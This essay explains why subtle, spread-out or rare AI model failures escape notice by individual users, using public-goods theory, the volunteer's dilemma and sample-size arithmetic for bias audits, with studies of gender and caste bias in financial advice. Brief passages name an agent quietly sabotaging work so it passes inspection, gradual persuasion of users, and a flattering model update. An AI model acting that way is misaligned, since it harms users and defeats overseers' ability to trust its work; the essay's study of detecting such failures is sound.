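# AI failures too subtle, spread out or rare for any one user to notice

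## Why do people who share one AI model leave the checking to others?

Most people who use AI rely on one of a few large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A model's provider, the company that runs it, serves the same model to a great many people, so a fault in the model reaches all of them. Suppose a provider changes a model overnight, and a million people start getting slightly worse answers. A student gets an explanation with a missing step, and a shop owner gets a list of suppliers that omits the cheapest one. Both answers are still usable, and the model sometimes gave answers like them before the change, so nobody complains.

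A user could find the fault with some effort. She would have to save the model's old answers, ask it the same questions again, compare the two sets and write to the provider. She would do all of that work herself, but the repair would improve the model for everyone, including people who never looked. Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the next. The repair of a shared model fits this definition fairly well, since a provider normally corrects the model once for all its users. People who benefit from other people's checking without doing any themselves are free-riding, though most of them don't know there is anything to check.

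Free-riding does little to discourage checks that directly benefit the person making them. Someone who looks up a drug dose before taking a pill protects herself whether or not anyone ever fixes the model. But if the model gave the wrong dose, people tend to skip the further step of working out whether it was a one-off or a regular error, and then telling someone who can act on it.

### What checking costs and what it returns

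Say that checking costs a user 10 dollars' worth of time, and that the repair is worth 1 dollar to each of a million users. A user who checks ends up 9 dollars worse off, so she leaves it alone, and the other 999,999 reason the same way. The group forgoes a million dollars of benefit that 10 dollars of work would have bought. This is rational apathy: not checking because one's own share of the benefit is smaller than the cost of the effort. If *c* is the cost of checking, *b* the benefit to each user and *N* the number of users, the trouble arises whenever

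*b* < *c* < *N* × *b*.

The left half explains why each user doesn't check. The right half makes the inaction a real loss, because a fault is worth finding only if the repair would benefit all users together enough to justify the effort. The number of users appears only in the right half, so having ten times as many users makes the loss ten times as large without changing what any one of them has reason to do.

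The example also overstates the checker's expected return, because it assumes that she always finds the fault and that the provider always repairs it. If the chance of both is 1 in 100, she spends time worth 10 dollars for an expected return of one cent.

Having everyone check would not solve the problem either, because a million users who each spent 10 dollars on checking would spend 10 million dollars to gain one million. With these numbers, it would be best for one person to check and the others to share the cost, at a thousandth of a cent each. But users have no easy way to agree on who should check or to collect the money.

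### Olson's argument about large groups

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the general form of this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a member of a large group receives only a small share of what the group gains, bears the whole burden of her own contribution, and can see that the result will hardly differ if she holds back. Many writers on politics had assumed that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it. Olson made exceptions for small groups and for groups with "coercion or some other special device", in words that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later quoted. Compulsory union dues are an example of coercion, and a benefit that goes only to contributors is an example of a special device. In other groups, Olson expected self-interested people to contribute nothing, a claim that, by Ostrom's account, became known as the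 "zero contribution thesis".

The users of the main AI models form enormous groups by Olson's standard. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI had told a press briefing ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The best figures for the other large assistants, collected in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (2026), are older or come from outside estimates.

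| Assistant | Users | Counted | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | weekly | OpenAI, December 2026, via DoNews |
| Gemini | over 1 billion | monthly | Alphabet, October 2026, via Rijo |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | monthly | Meta, May 2025, via The News in Data |
| Claude | about 245 million | monthly | Sensor Tower estimate, May 2026, via The News in Data |
| Grok | 117 million | monthly | SpaceX filing, figure for March 2026, via The News in Data |

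These counts are not strictly comparable, because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one and each company decides who counts as a user. In May the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million monthly users for Gemini, while Google announced 900 million. An assistant is also not the same as a model, because providers run several models under one name. Still, use is heavily concentrated. According to Rijo, the measurement firm Comscore found that 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026 went to ChatGPT and 30% to Gemini, though Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error. The million people in the opening example would be fewer than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users.

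Olson's conclusion is too strong if taken literally. People do produce public goods, and *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists how they manage this, given the incentives, among the questions in political science. The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected to Olson's claim about group size because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. Her objection has some force for AI models, since finding a fault takes about the same work whether a thousand people or a billion share the model. A huge group therefore needs no more willing checkers than a small one and is much more likely to contain them. Some users enjoy hunting for faults, some do it for a living, and others have a great deal at stake. OpenAI said in 2026 that more than two million businesses used its models, according to CTV News, and a firm that answers its customers through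 a model could lose far more than 10 dollars if the model got slightly worse. Olson's own theory predicts that such a firm will check, much as a large shareholder watches a company more closely than a small one does.

A few people will probably check the model, each looking at what matters to them with the evidence they happen to have. A firm that uses a model to answer billing queries will check how it handles those queries. The firm has little reason to find out whether the same model gives worse medical advice to teenagers, and no data to test it.

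### The older case of scattered shareholders

Three decades before Olson, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described similar inaction among people with their own money at stake. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), they showed that many of the largest American companies had so many small shareholders that none could direct the business. No shareholder of the telephone company AT&T held as much as 1% of its stock. Berle and Means judged that managers, who owned little of the companies they ran, controlled 44% of the 200 largest corporations outside finance.

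Shareholders face the same arithmetic as in the case of the 10-dollar check. If someone owns a ten-thousandth of a company and her inspection of its managers raises the company's value by a million dollars, she gains 100 dollars. If the inspection takes a week, she would do better to skip it, or to sell her shares if she distrusts the managers.

Like these shareholders, users of a shared model are numerous, scattered and individually unimportant to the people in charge. The comparison is otherwise loose, and most of the differences leave users worse off. Shareholders elect directors, and although a small shareholder's vote rarely decides anything, an outsider who wants to replace the managers can gather support from many of them. Users of an AI model have no vote. They can leave, as shareholders can sell, but most pay nothing, so the company loses no subscription revenue when they go. By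 OpenAI's figures, only about one ChatGPT user in twelve has a subscription.

Shareholders also have a common record of performance. A listed company publishes accounts that an outside auditor has examined, and its share price reflects the opinions of everyone who trades in it, but each user of an AI model sees only her own conversations. Providers test their models, but Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that existing evaluation concentrates on the model by itself and so may be less sensitive to the ways an assistant underperforms within a wider system of people and institutions. Providers are also testing their own products, whereas an auditor comes from outside the company.

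Unlike shareholders, who know which company they own, users may not know which AI model they used. Rijo reports that on 9 October 2026 Google withdrew two of the three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, and that its help pages gave no reason. Four days later Google released a more capable model only to paying consumers. A careful reader of Google's help pages could have learned of the first change. But two people who both say that "Gemini" got worse in October may be talking about different models, and a third who noticed nothing may have been on a paid plan. Anyone pooling their impressions would first have to sort them by model.

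Users have one advantage over shareholders. A small shareholder in a steel company never sees inside the mill, but a user works with the product every day and can judge much of it as she goes. How much that helps depends on whether the fault shows in the part she uses.

### A game-theoretic version for AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applied Olson's argument to people who use AI. Each person in Hila's model either verifies the AI's output where needed or delegates, accepting whatever is good enough to pass. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, but all would do better if everyone verified than if everyone delegated. A person does best by delegating while others verify, second best when everyone verifies, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by verifying while others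 delegate.

The good at stake in Hila's game is a society's general standard of checking rather than the repair of one faulty model, and this changes the remedy. Everyone gains if everyone checks, so the natural remedies are norms and workplace rules that get more people to do it. In the repair example, universal checking wastes nine million dollars, and the remedy is to get a few people to check on behalf of the rest.

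Hila also offers a reason why checking might decline as use spreads. The benefit to a person of delegating is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*,

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take, and *r* the advantage of doing as others do. Past some level of adoption quality starts to fall, because errors spread and people get out of practice at judging them. But the last term goes on growing, and the effort stays low, so delegation can remain attractive to each person while the results get worse for all. Providers may add to this. Hila argues that a company that profits from heavy use has reason to make its model seem trustworthy, through fluent and confident answers, and that this can come apart from making it reliable.

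All of this is theory, and Hila estimates neither *r* nor the point at which quality starts to fall. Hila also expects that a minority of careful users could persist and prevent full delegation. Ostrom, as Hila recounts, found that real groups often escape Olson's trap when members deal with one another repeatedly, talk, and favour those who reciprocate. Members of a school project group or a small firm can do this, but a billion strangers who each talk to the same model in private mostly cannot.

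### Failures one user can see, and failures that take many

How much this matters depends on the fault. A visible failure is one that a user can recognise from a single output, such as a program that will not run or a contract summary that names the wrong parties. A statistical failure shows only when someone compares many outputs, users or dates. If a model rates job applications from one group slightly lower than equally good ones from another, each rating may look defensible on its own. Finding such failures takes aggregate monitoring, which means collecting and comparing evidence from many users.

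The basic measure is the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of outputs or users exposed to them. Thirty wrong answers in a thousand make a failure rate of 3%. That figure alone can't show whether something has gone wrong, because every model makes some mistakes. It has to be compared with the rate among similar users or outputs without the suspected fault, such as people still on last month's version, where the rate might be 2%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a person or an automated monitor wrongly flags. Even a low rate creates a lot of work at the scale of these services. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% wrongly flags 10,000 of every million harmless answers.

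Four kinds of failure are especially hard for one user to catch. A small bias shifts a model's answers for or against some group, product or opinion by too little to notice in any one answer. Gradual persuasion changes a user's opinions or choices over many conversations that each seem ordinary. A rare dangerous output, such as encouragement to someone in a mental health crisis, may be obvious where it occurs, but it reaches so few people that each case looks like an isolated accident. Quiet sabotage can occur when an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing software) deliberately includes a flaw in work that passes inspection.

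## Why is free-riding worst for failures that no single user can see?

If an assistant writes a program that won't run, one user who sends the provider the program and the error message has supplied most of what a repair requires. If a model scores a job application 6 out of 10 when it would have given an equally good one from another group a 7, the user who sends in that single score has told the provider next to nothing. The argument that free-riding does most damage to the detection of statistical failures builds on this difference, in four steps:

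1. One report is enough to expose a visible failure.
2. Exposing a statistical failure takes many observations.
3. Each of those observations is worth almost nothing without the others.
4. A self-interested user therefore has less reason to contribute the more observations it takes, and beyond some number she has no reason at all.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from what a statistical failure is. Step 1 is a little idealised. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one person's bad experience need not mean a fault in the system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users, but only after many of them had complained online. Still, someone who has seen a visible failure can usually show it to others. Step 4 is more open to dispute, and game theory helps to show how far it holds.

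### Best efforts and summed efforts

Economists traditionally assumed that people's contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when many people pursue a discovery that would benefit them all. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the combined effort put into one wall, on that wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

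Reports of a visible failure fit the best-shot rule, because once the provider has one good report, the rest add little. Evidence of a statistical failure is closer to a simple sum, in which each report adds to the total.

One bug report can secure the whole benefit under the best-shot rule, so if 999,999 users free-ride on a single reporter, the group has still reached the best possible outcome. This seems to conflict with Hirshleifer's conclusion that people undersupply a public good more badly under that rule than under simple addition. Laboratory tests in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) also found that free-riding is greatest under the best-shot rule. But people in Hirshleifer's model choose how much to contribute. The top contributor stops when more effort is no longer worth it to her, although the others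 would gain if she went on, and everyone else gives nothing. A user either sends a bug report or doesn't, so she can't undersupply it by stopping partway.

Observations of a statistical failure also have to reach a threshold before they are useful. A provider with half the observations needed to establish a bias may have nothing to act on, whereas half the money for a park still buys a smaller park. Much of the harm from free-riding on these failures comes from this threshold.

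Varian found that when the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Similarly, if a fault can be reproduced at will, one user could supply every observation herself, for example by sending the model thousands of invented job applications. But she can't reproduce what months of conversation did to other people's opinions, or discover alone what the model told the few users who were in a crisis.

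### When one report is enough

Suppose a fault is visible, its repair is worth 10 dollars to each user, and writing a report takes a dollar's worth of time. This is a much easier case than that of the user who had to spend 10 dollars hunting for a fault whose repair was worth 1 dollar to her. Each user would gladly report the fault if she knew that nobody else would, but she would prefer to leave it to someone else.

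The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma. His paper *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) connected it with "diffusion of responsibility", people's tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. The standard solution assumes that all *N* users are alike, decide at the same time without talking to each other, and report with the same probability *p*. As before, *c* is a user's cost, now of reporting, and *b* is what the repair is worth to her.

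A user who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain. A user who stays silent gets *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 users reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise everybody would make the same one and somebody would want to change her mind. Setting them equal gives

(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c* / *b*.

The left side is the chance that none of the others reports. To get the chance that nobody at all reports, multiply by one more factor of (1 − *p*):

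chance of silence = (*c* / *b*)^(*N* / (*N* − 1)).

With *c*/*b* = 0.1, the chance that nobody reports the failure is 1% for two users and about 8% for ten. As the group grows, it approaches *c*/*b*, or 10%, so about 90% of such failures still reach the provider even when the model has a very large number of users. With a million users, each reports with a probability of only 2.3 in a million, so the provider can expect two or three reports.

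Free-riding does cause a loss here. Each user expects to end up with *b* − *c*, the same as if she reported for certain. The chance to free-ride gains her nothing on average, because the risk that nobody reports offsets the effort she saves when someone else does. But the loss is limited and hardly grows with the size of the group.

Actual behaviour may be even better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, although the theory predicts a rise. Adding some randomness to the model of people's choices could explain this, and some subjects also volunteered much more readily than others. Among a million users, a few people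 who act on impulse or habit are enough to ensure that someone volunteers.

### When it takes many reports

Now suppose that the provider repairs a fault only after receiving *k* reports. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed games of this kind, in which a group gets a public good only if enough members contribute. In the version that fits reporting, nobody gets back a contribution that turns out to be useless, just as a user can't recover the time she spent on a report that led nowhere.

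One user's report changes the outcome only if exactly *k* − 1 of the others report. With fewer, hers isn't enough, and with more, the repair happens without her. If each of the others reports with probability *p*, the chance that hers is decisive is

*C*(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*),

where *C*(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to pick *k* − 1 reporters from *N* − 1 people. Reporting pays only if this chance, multiplied by *b*, is at least *c*. In other words, the chance of being decisive must be at least *c*/*b*.

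There is a limit to how large that chance can be. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, show that it peaks when *p* = (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which means that the others send *k* − 1 reports on average. Even then the actual number will vary. If the average is 99, the number will typically miss it by ten or so in either direction, and the chance of exactly 99 is only about 4%. In a very large group the peak is close to

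1 / √(2π(*k* − 1)),

which shrinks as *k* grows. With *c*/*b* = 0.1, this falls below the required 10% once *k* exceeds about 16. The exact limit for large groups is 10.2% at 16 reports and 9.9% at 17. Beyond that point, if the others all decide independently and report with the same probability, no self-interested user has reason to report, whatever that probability is.

The table applies Nöldeke and Peña's formulas to a very large group in which the burden of making a report is a tenth of the repair's value to each user. The last column shows the chance that enough reports arrive, assuming the most favourable of the equilibria in which all users follow the same strategy.

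| Reports required | Highest chance that one report is decisive | Chance that enough users report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 37% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 81% |
| 10 | 13% | 70% |
| 16 | 10.2% | 52% |
| 17 | 9.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0% |

The chance declines gradually at first, then drops from about a half to zero when one more report is required. If reports cost more, the drop happens at a smaller number of required reports. In one of Nöldeke and Peña's examples, six contributions are required and each costs a fifth of the benefit. When the group has more than 22 members, nobody contributes in the only equilibrium of this kind.

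Even the better results in the table depend on some luck. If one report is enough and all users know about the fault, they won't all stay silent, since any of them would gain by reporting it. But when two or more reports are needed, universal silence is always an equilibrium, however easy reporting is, because a lone report achieves nothing. A group that could get five reports 81% of the time may therefore get none because nobody expects anyone else to report.

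### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 16 comes from a very simple model in which users are identical and self-interested, don't communicate, and all know the costs, the benefits and how many reports will bring about a repair. The result depends heavily on several of these assumptions.

The problem would disappear if users could agree on a list of who should report, but strangers have no way of drawing one up. Suppose exactly 1,000 named people were to report and everyone else was to stay silent. Each of the 1,000 would know that her report was decisive, so each would send it, and this arrangement is also an equilibrium of the game.

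Users also don't know how many reports it takes to make a provider act. McBride (2003) added uncertainty about this kind of threshold to Palfrey and Rosenthal's game and found that more uncertainty raises participation if the benefit to each person is large enough and lowers it if the benefit is small. Fixing a slight bias tends to benefit each user only a little, so uncertainty probably makes users less likely to report one.

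Differences between people can change the results. In Nöldeke and Peña's own model, larger groups have lower chances of success, but they mention a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which each person's costs and benefits are private information and people do better on average in larger groups. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite empirical studies in which group size had a positive effect. There is little reason to expect reporting on a real AI service to stop at the seventeenth report. The more reliable result is that one person's chance of being decisive falls with the square root of the number of reports required, which weakens any reason to contribute that depends on being decisive.

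### Cheap reports and keen users

Because of the same square root, cutting the time a report takes to a tenth raises the number of reports that self-interested users could supply about a hundredfold. If a report takes 10 cents' worth of time rather than a dollar's, and the repair is still worth 10 dollars to each user, the limit rises from 16 reports to about 1,600. If it takes a single click worth one cent, the limit is about 159,000. Silence would remain an equilibrium, but people who click because an answer annoyed them aren't calculating the chance that their report will be decisive.

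Some people also like to help. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member a $10 bonus. Any member with a bonus could volunteer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that the one without would get most of a bonus too. Only the first volunteer paid. Everyone had 30 seconds to decide, so a subject who only wanted the unlucky member to get something could wait until the last moment and hope that somebody else would volunteer.

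Many subjects volunteered as soon as they could. The researchers classed them as "let-me-do-it" types, people who want to do the good deed themselves. When volunteering cost 1 dollar, they made up 22% of subjects if volunteers were anonymous and 36% if the researchers announced their names. When it cost 4 dollars, the shares were 15% and 19%. About a fifth of subjects at the lower cost and two fifths at the higher cost refused to help even when nobody else could. The researchers concluded that there were enough let-me-do-it types to overcome free-riding, unless a task needs widespread participation.

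Getting 1,000 reports from a million users doesn't require widespread participation. If even 1% of users behaved like the keenest subjects, they could supply 10,000. Public-spirited users also have far more reason to contribute than selfish ones. If a repair is worth $10 to each of a million users and requires 1,000 reports, one report has at best about a 1.3% chance of being decisive. Its expected value is then about 13 cents to the person who sends it, but about $126,000 to all the users together.

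So unwillingness alone probably wouldn't stop a large group from supplying a few thousand reports, and step 4 of the argument is too strong as a description of real people. But the subjects in the experiment knew who needed help and that one payment would provide it. Users complain about what annoys them, and a user whose answer leans slightly towards one brand of washing machine has nothing to complain about. Dai and colleagues note that social media posts reveal the faults that make good posts, whereas some failures affect only a small share of users and are hard to turn into a popular joke.

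### Are users unwilling, or unable to see?

We can separate the two explanations by supposing that every user would happily give up an hour to help the others. Visible failures would then reach the provider at once, but statistical failures would mostly continue, because each user would still see an answer that seems fine. In the threshold game, everyone knows there is a fault and decides only whether to report it. That describes users who have heard of a suspicion and been asked for evidence, but hardly anyone is in that position before somebody has found the fault.

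Experience with the model may not help a user notice more of its failures. Hila describes how people adjust their checking habits based on how competent the model seems, which errors they detect, and how much effort checking takes. A slight bias produces no errors that the user detects, so a user who adapts sensibly to her own experience will come to trust the model more and check it less. If she is busy, she may stop checking altogether.

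Nobody can shirk a duty to report a failure she hasn't noticed, which is a serious objection to blaming free-riding. But the free-riding then happens earlier, when evidence has to be pooled. Users together hold evidence that none of them holds alone, so finding the fault requires someone to set up a pool of answers, enough users to contribute theirs, and someone to analyse the result. If the pool reveals a fault, the repair helps everyone, including users who contributed nothing, so the pooled evidence is itself a public good.

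The incentives to create the pool are worse than those to report a known fault. Setting it up takes only one volunteer, but it might cost that person thousands of dollars and return 10 dollars. Contributing an answer is cheap, but users have to decide whether to contribute before anyone knows whether there is a fault. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 50, a repair worth 10 dollars has an expected value of 20 cents. If a contribution costs 10 cents, the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.01 for a known fault to 0.5 for a possible one. At 0.5, self-interested users in a large group wouldn't supply even two observations, compared with the 1,600 they could supply for a known fault.

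No single user can see a statistical failure, and none has enough to gain from creating the means to see it, so blindness and unwillingness are partly the same problem. They still need different remedies. Rewarding reports or simplifying the form will bring in more reports of faults that users already notice, but finding a fault that nobody notices requires someone to compare many users' conversations. A provider that keeps those conversations doesn't need a thousand people to each decide to contribute, so the threshold game doesn't describe its position, though it may still lack a reason to look.

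### Do harms too small to notice count?

The argument so far assumes that unnoticed failures do some harm. A sceptic might reply that if no user can tell a faulty answer from a sound one, then nobody is worse off, and the total harm is zero however many users there are.

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this way of thinking in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the machine's switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers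 and thought it absurd to excuse them.

Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that each torturer does a great deal of harm, spread thinly over a thousand people. This assumes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. The other relies only on what the torturers do together and doesn't need that assumption. Parfit also described a Single Torturer who comes to work alone, finds that natural causes have already put the victims in fairly severe pain, and presses the button once. The second explanation can't show that he acts wrongly, because there is no group. Parfit still thought him guilty, though he acknowledged that some people disagree.

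Like the Single Torturer, a provider whose model leaves each of a million users very slightly worse off acts alone, and its effect on each person may never add up to anything that person could feel. Unlike the torturer, it need not intend any harm. To count harm that no one can feel, one has to accept Parfit's more disputed claim.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects that claim for pain. Kagan argues that if a victim can't tell whether 777 or 778 switches are on, the extra switch hasn't increased his pain, even if it has increased the current. But Kagan thinks that in many supposed cases of imperceptible harm, most acts do no harm and a few trigger a large one. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order and so affects how many chickens farms raise and slaughter. A customer who doesn't know where the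 count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so on average her purchase causes farms to raise and slaughter one more chicken.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, answers the sceptic without settling whether pain can grow unnoticed. Imagine a machine with power levels from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (horrible), and suppose that no level is worse than the one just below it. One lottery ticket puts the victim at a random level from 0 to 999. A second ticket does the same, then raises the level by one. If no single step makes him worse off, the second ticket is no worse than the first. But both tickets offer the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the first includes a chance of no pain and the second an equal chance of horrible pain, so the second is plainly worse. So either some single step does make the victim worse off, or an act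 can be wrong even though it is sure to make nobody worse off. The sceptic's argument fails in both cases. It doesn't follow that every small step does harm, and Elga leaves aside the separate objection that a tiny chance of making a difference is too small to matter.

For many failures of AI models, the harm is closer to Kagan's butcher than to Parfit's torturers. If a model scores one group's job applications a tenth of a point too low, most applicants get the same result they would have had anyway. A few fall just below the cut-off and lose an interview. They feel the loss but cannot know that the model caused it. The harm falls on a few people whom nobody can name, and it can be counted in the ordinary way. Shrader-Frechette (1987) recommended something similar in a reply to Parfit, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of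 people better than his framework does.

Some AI failures may be spread as thinly as the harms Parfit described. If a change made answers slightly wordier and each of a billion users lost one second, they would lose about 32 years in total. Parfit thought that people who ignore such effects are applying a morality suited to small communities, where anyone who does serious harm can expect to meet someone with an obvious complaint. In one of his examples, a commuter drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. None of them loses enough time to complain about, but together they lose more than half an hour.

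## How many answers must be compared before a small bias shows?

A woman who asks an AI model how to invest her savings gets one answer. To tell whether the model treated her differently because she is a woman, she would also need the answer it would have given a man with the same savings and the same question. The model never produced that answer, so she can't make the comparison, however carefully she reads her own.

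She could ask again as a man, but models vary their answers even to the same question. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues sent requests for advice to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five times each. The share of savings it recommended putting into stocks typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points from one attempt to the next. When the researchers labelled otherwise identical requests as coming from a woman rather than a man, the recommended share in diversified stock funds fell by an average of 0.54 points. The random variation is about twelve times as large as the bias, so she would learn almost nothing from a single extra question.

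Even a large bias can stay hidden if each user sees only one side of it. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy dilemmas, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). About 70% of the time, the chatbots advised going ahead with a plan that was already in force. They did so only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off came up as a new proposal. A political staffer who asks about a policy sees only one of these answers, because the policy either exists or doesn't. Asking a second chatbot wouldn't help her much, because only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered.

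### Repeating a request with one thing changed

In a paired audit, the auditor writes two copies of a request that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated group, sends both to the model and compares the answers. She repeats this with many other requests so that random variation averages out. If one version keeps getting worse answers, the detail she changed must be the cause.

Labour economists have long tested employers for bias by sending them applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name. A model is much easier to test because it can answer thousands of applications in an afternoon and, if each is sent in a fresh conversation, has no memory of the previous ones. User complaints may also hint at a bias, but they don't include the model's answer to an otherwise identical request for comparison.

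### The sample-size formula

Suppose a model recommends an interview for 50% of applicants from one group and 48% of equally good applicants from another. The number of answers an auditor needs from each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates. The part in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. Each term is largest when the rate is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. The divisor is the square of the gap, so a gap half as wide takes about four times as many answers.

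The number 7.84, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², determines how reliable the audit will be. Both 1.96 and 0.84 are measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between the gap an auditor observes and the true gap.

- **1.96** is the threshold for declaring a bias. If the model had no bias, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, in 5% of audits. This is the audit's false alarm rate.
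- **0.84** is a safety margin. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all audits would miss it through bad luck. If it is 0.84 standard errors wider, 80% of audits will detect it. Statisticians call this percentage the power of the test.

For rates of 50% and 48%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.0004, or about 9,800 answers per group. A user who asked five relevant questions a day, half of them in the name of someone from the other group, would need more than ten years to collect enough answers for both groups. By then the provider would have replaced the model many times. If a million people a day asked the same model such questions, they would produce enough answers in about half an hour.

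| Rates compared | Answers needed per group | Time for one user asking five questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 34% | 27 | 11 days |
| 50% and 40% | 380 | 5 months |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 1.7 years |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 | 10.7 years |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 | 43 years |
| 50% and 49.5% | 156,800 | 172 years |

The formula assumes every answer is independent of the others. Comparing answers in pairs can considerably reduce the number needed. Suppose both versions of a request get the same verdict in 90% of pairs, while 6% of pairs favour the first group and 4% favour the second. The gap is still two points, but about 1,950 pairs are enough to detect it, because pairs that agree add no noise. Repeating questions increases the number needed, because an auditor who asks the same ten questions a thousand times each will learn a lot about those ten but little about any others.

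### Audits of financial advice

For their audit, Choukhmane and colleagues, economists at MIT and Stanford, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a model and seek advice. They kept the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added the label "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each at random. They could then separate the effect of the label from the effect of what men and women had written. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. Requests written by women led to a share 0.96 percentage points lower than men's requests with the same label.

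Simply comparing the advice given to men and women would have shown a gap of 1.5 points, almost three times the effect of the label. Some of the difference in what people wrote surely reflects what they wanted, since men mentioned stocks more often and women debt. But if the model also reacts to how women phrase things, part of the 0.96 points is bias too.

Labels for race made no detectable difference. The standard error for the comparison between Black and white users was 0.18 points, so by the arithmetic above the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a point (2.8 × 0.18) and could easily have missed a smaller one. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that providers may have trained their models to ignore explicit statements of race, and that subtler signs such as names or dialect could still have an effect.

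Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, reported far larger gaps in 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to requests for financial advice from invented Indians. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following its advice. When the requests mentioned neither caste nor district, the model estimated that men would end up with 46.8% more on average than women with otherwise identical profiles. A few very high estimates, especially for older people, inflate the averages, but the median for men was still 20% higher.

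Much of this gap came from the starting amounts the model assigned, which were 60.1% higher for men than for women. The advice then added about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women. Profiles from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups once treated as "untouchable", ended up about 114,000 rupees below profiles in the General category.

When Mahajan's profiles also named a district, the average gender gap after advice fell from 46.8% to 7.9%. Mahajan infers that the model relies more heavily on gender when a profile omits where a person lives. That may be right, but Mahajan's breakdown of the dataset lists only one age for the district profiles, while the other profiles range from 18 to 70. Since the gender gap grows with age, this age difference probably explains some of the fall.

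### Audits of wording and stereotypes

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether models react to the way women tend to write. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version contained more of the features linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct. Four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 and smaller ones from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families) then answered both versions.

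The wording associated with women generally led to plainer and less formal replies, most clearly for emails and job applications. The researchers ran 72 comparisons of complexity, across six measures, four models and three kinds of document. With a false alarm rate of 5%, chance would produce three or four positive results. Many of their results passed a stricter threshold of 0.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

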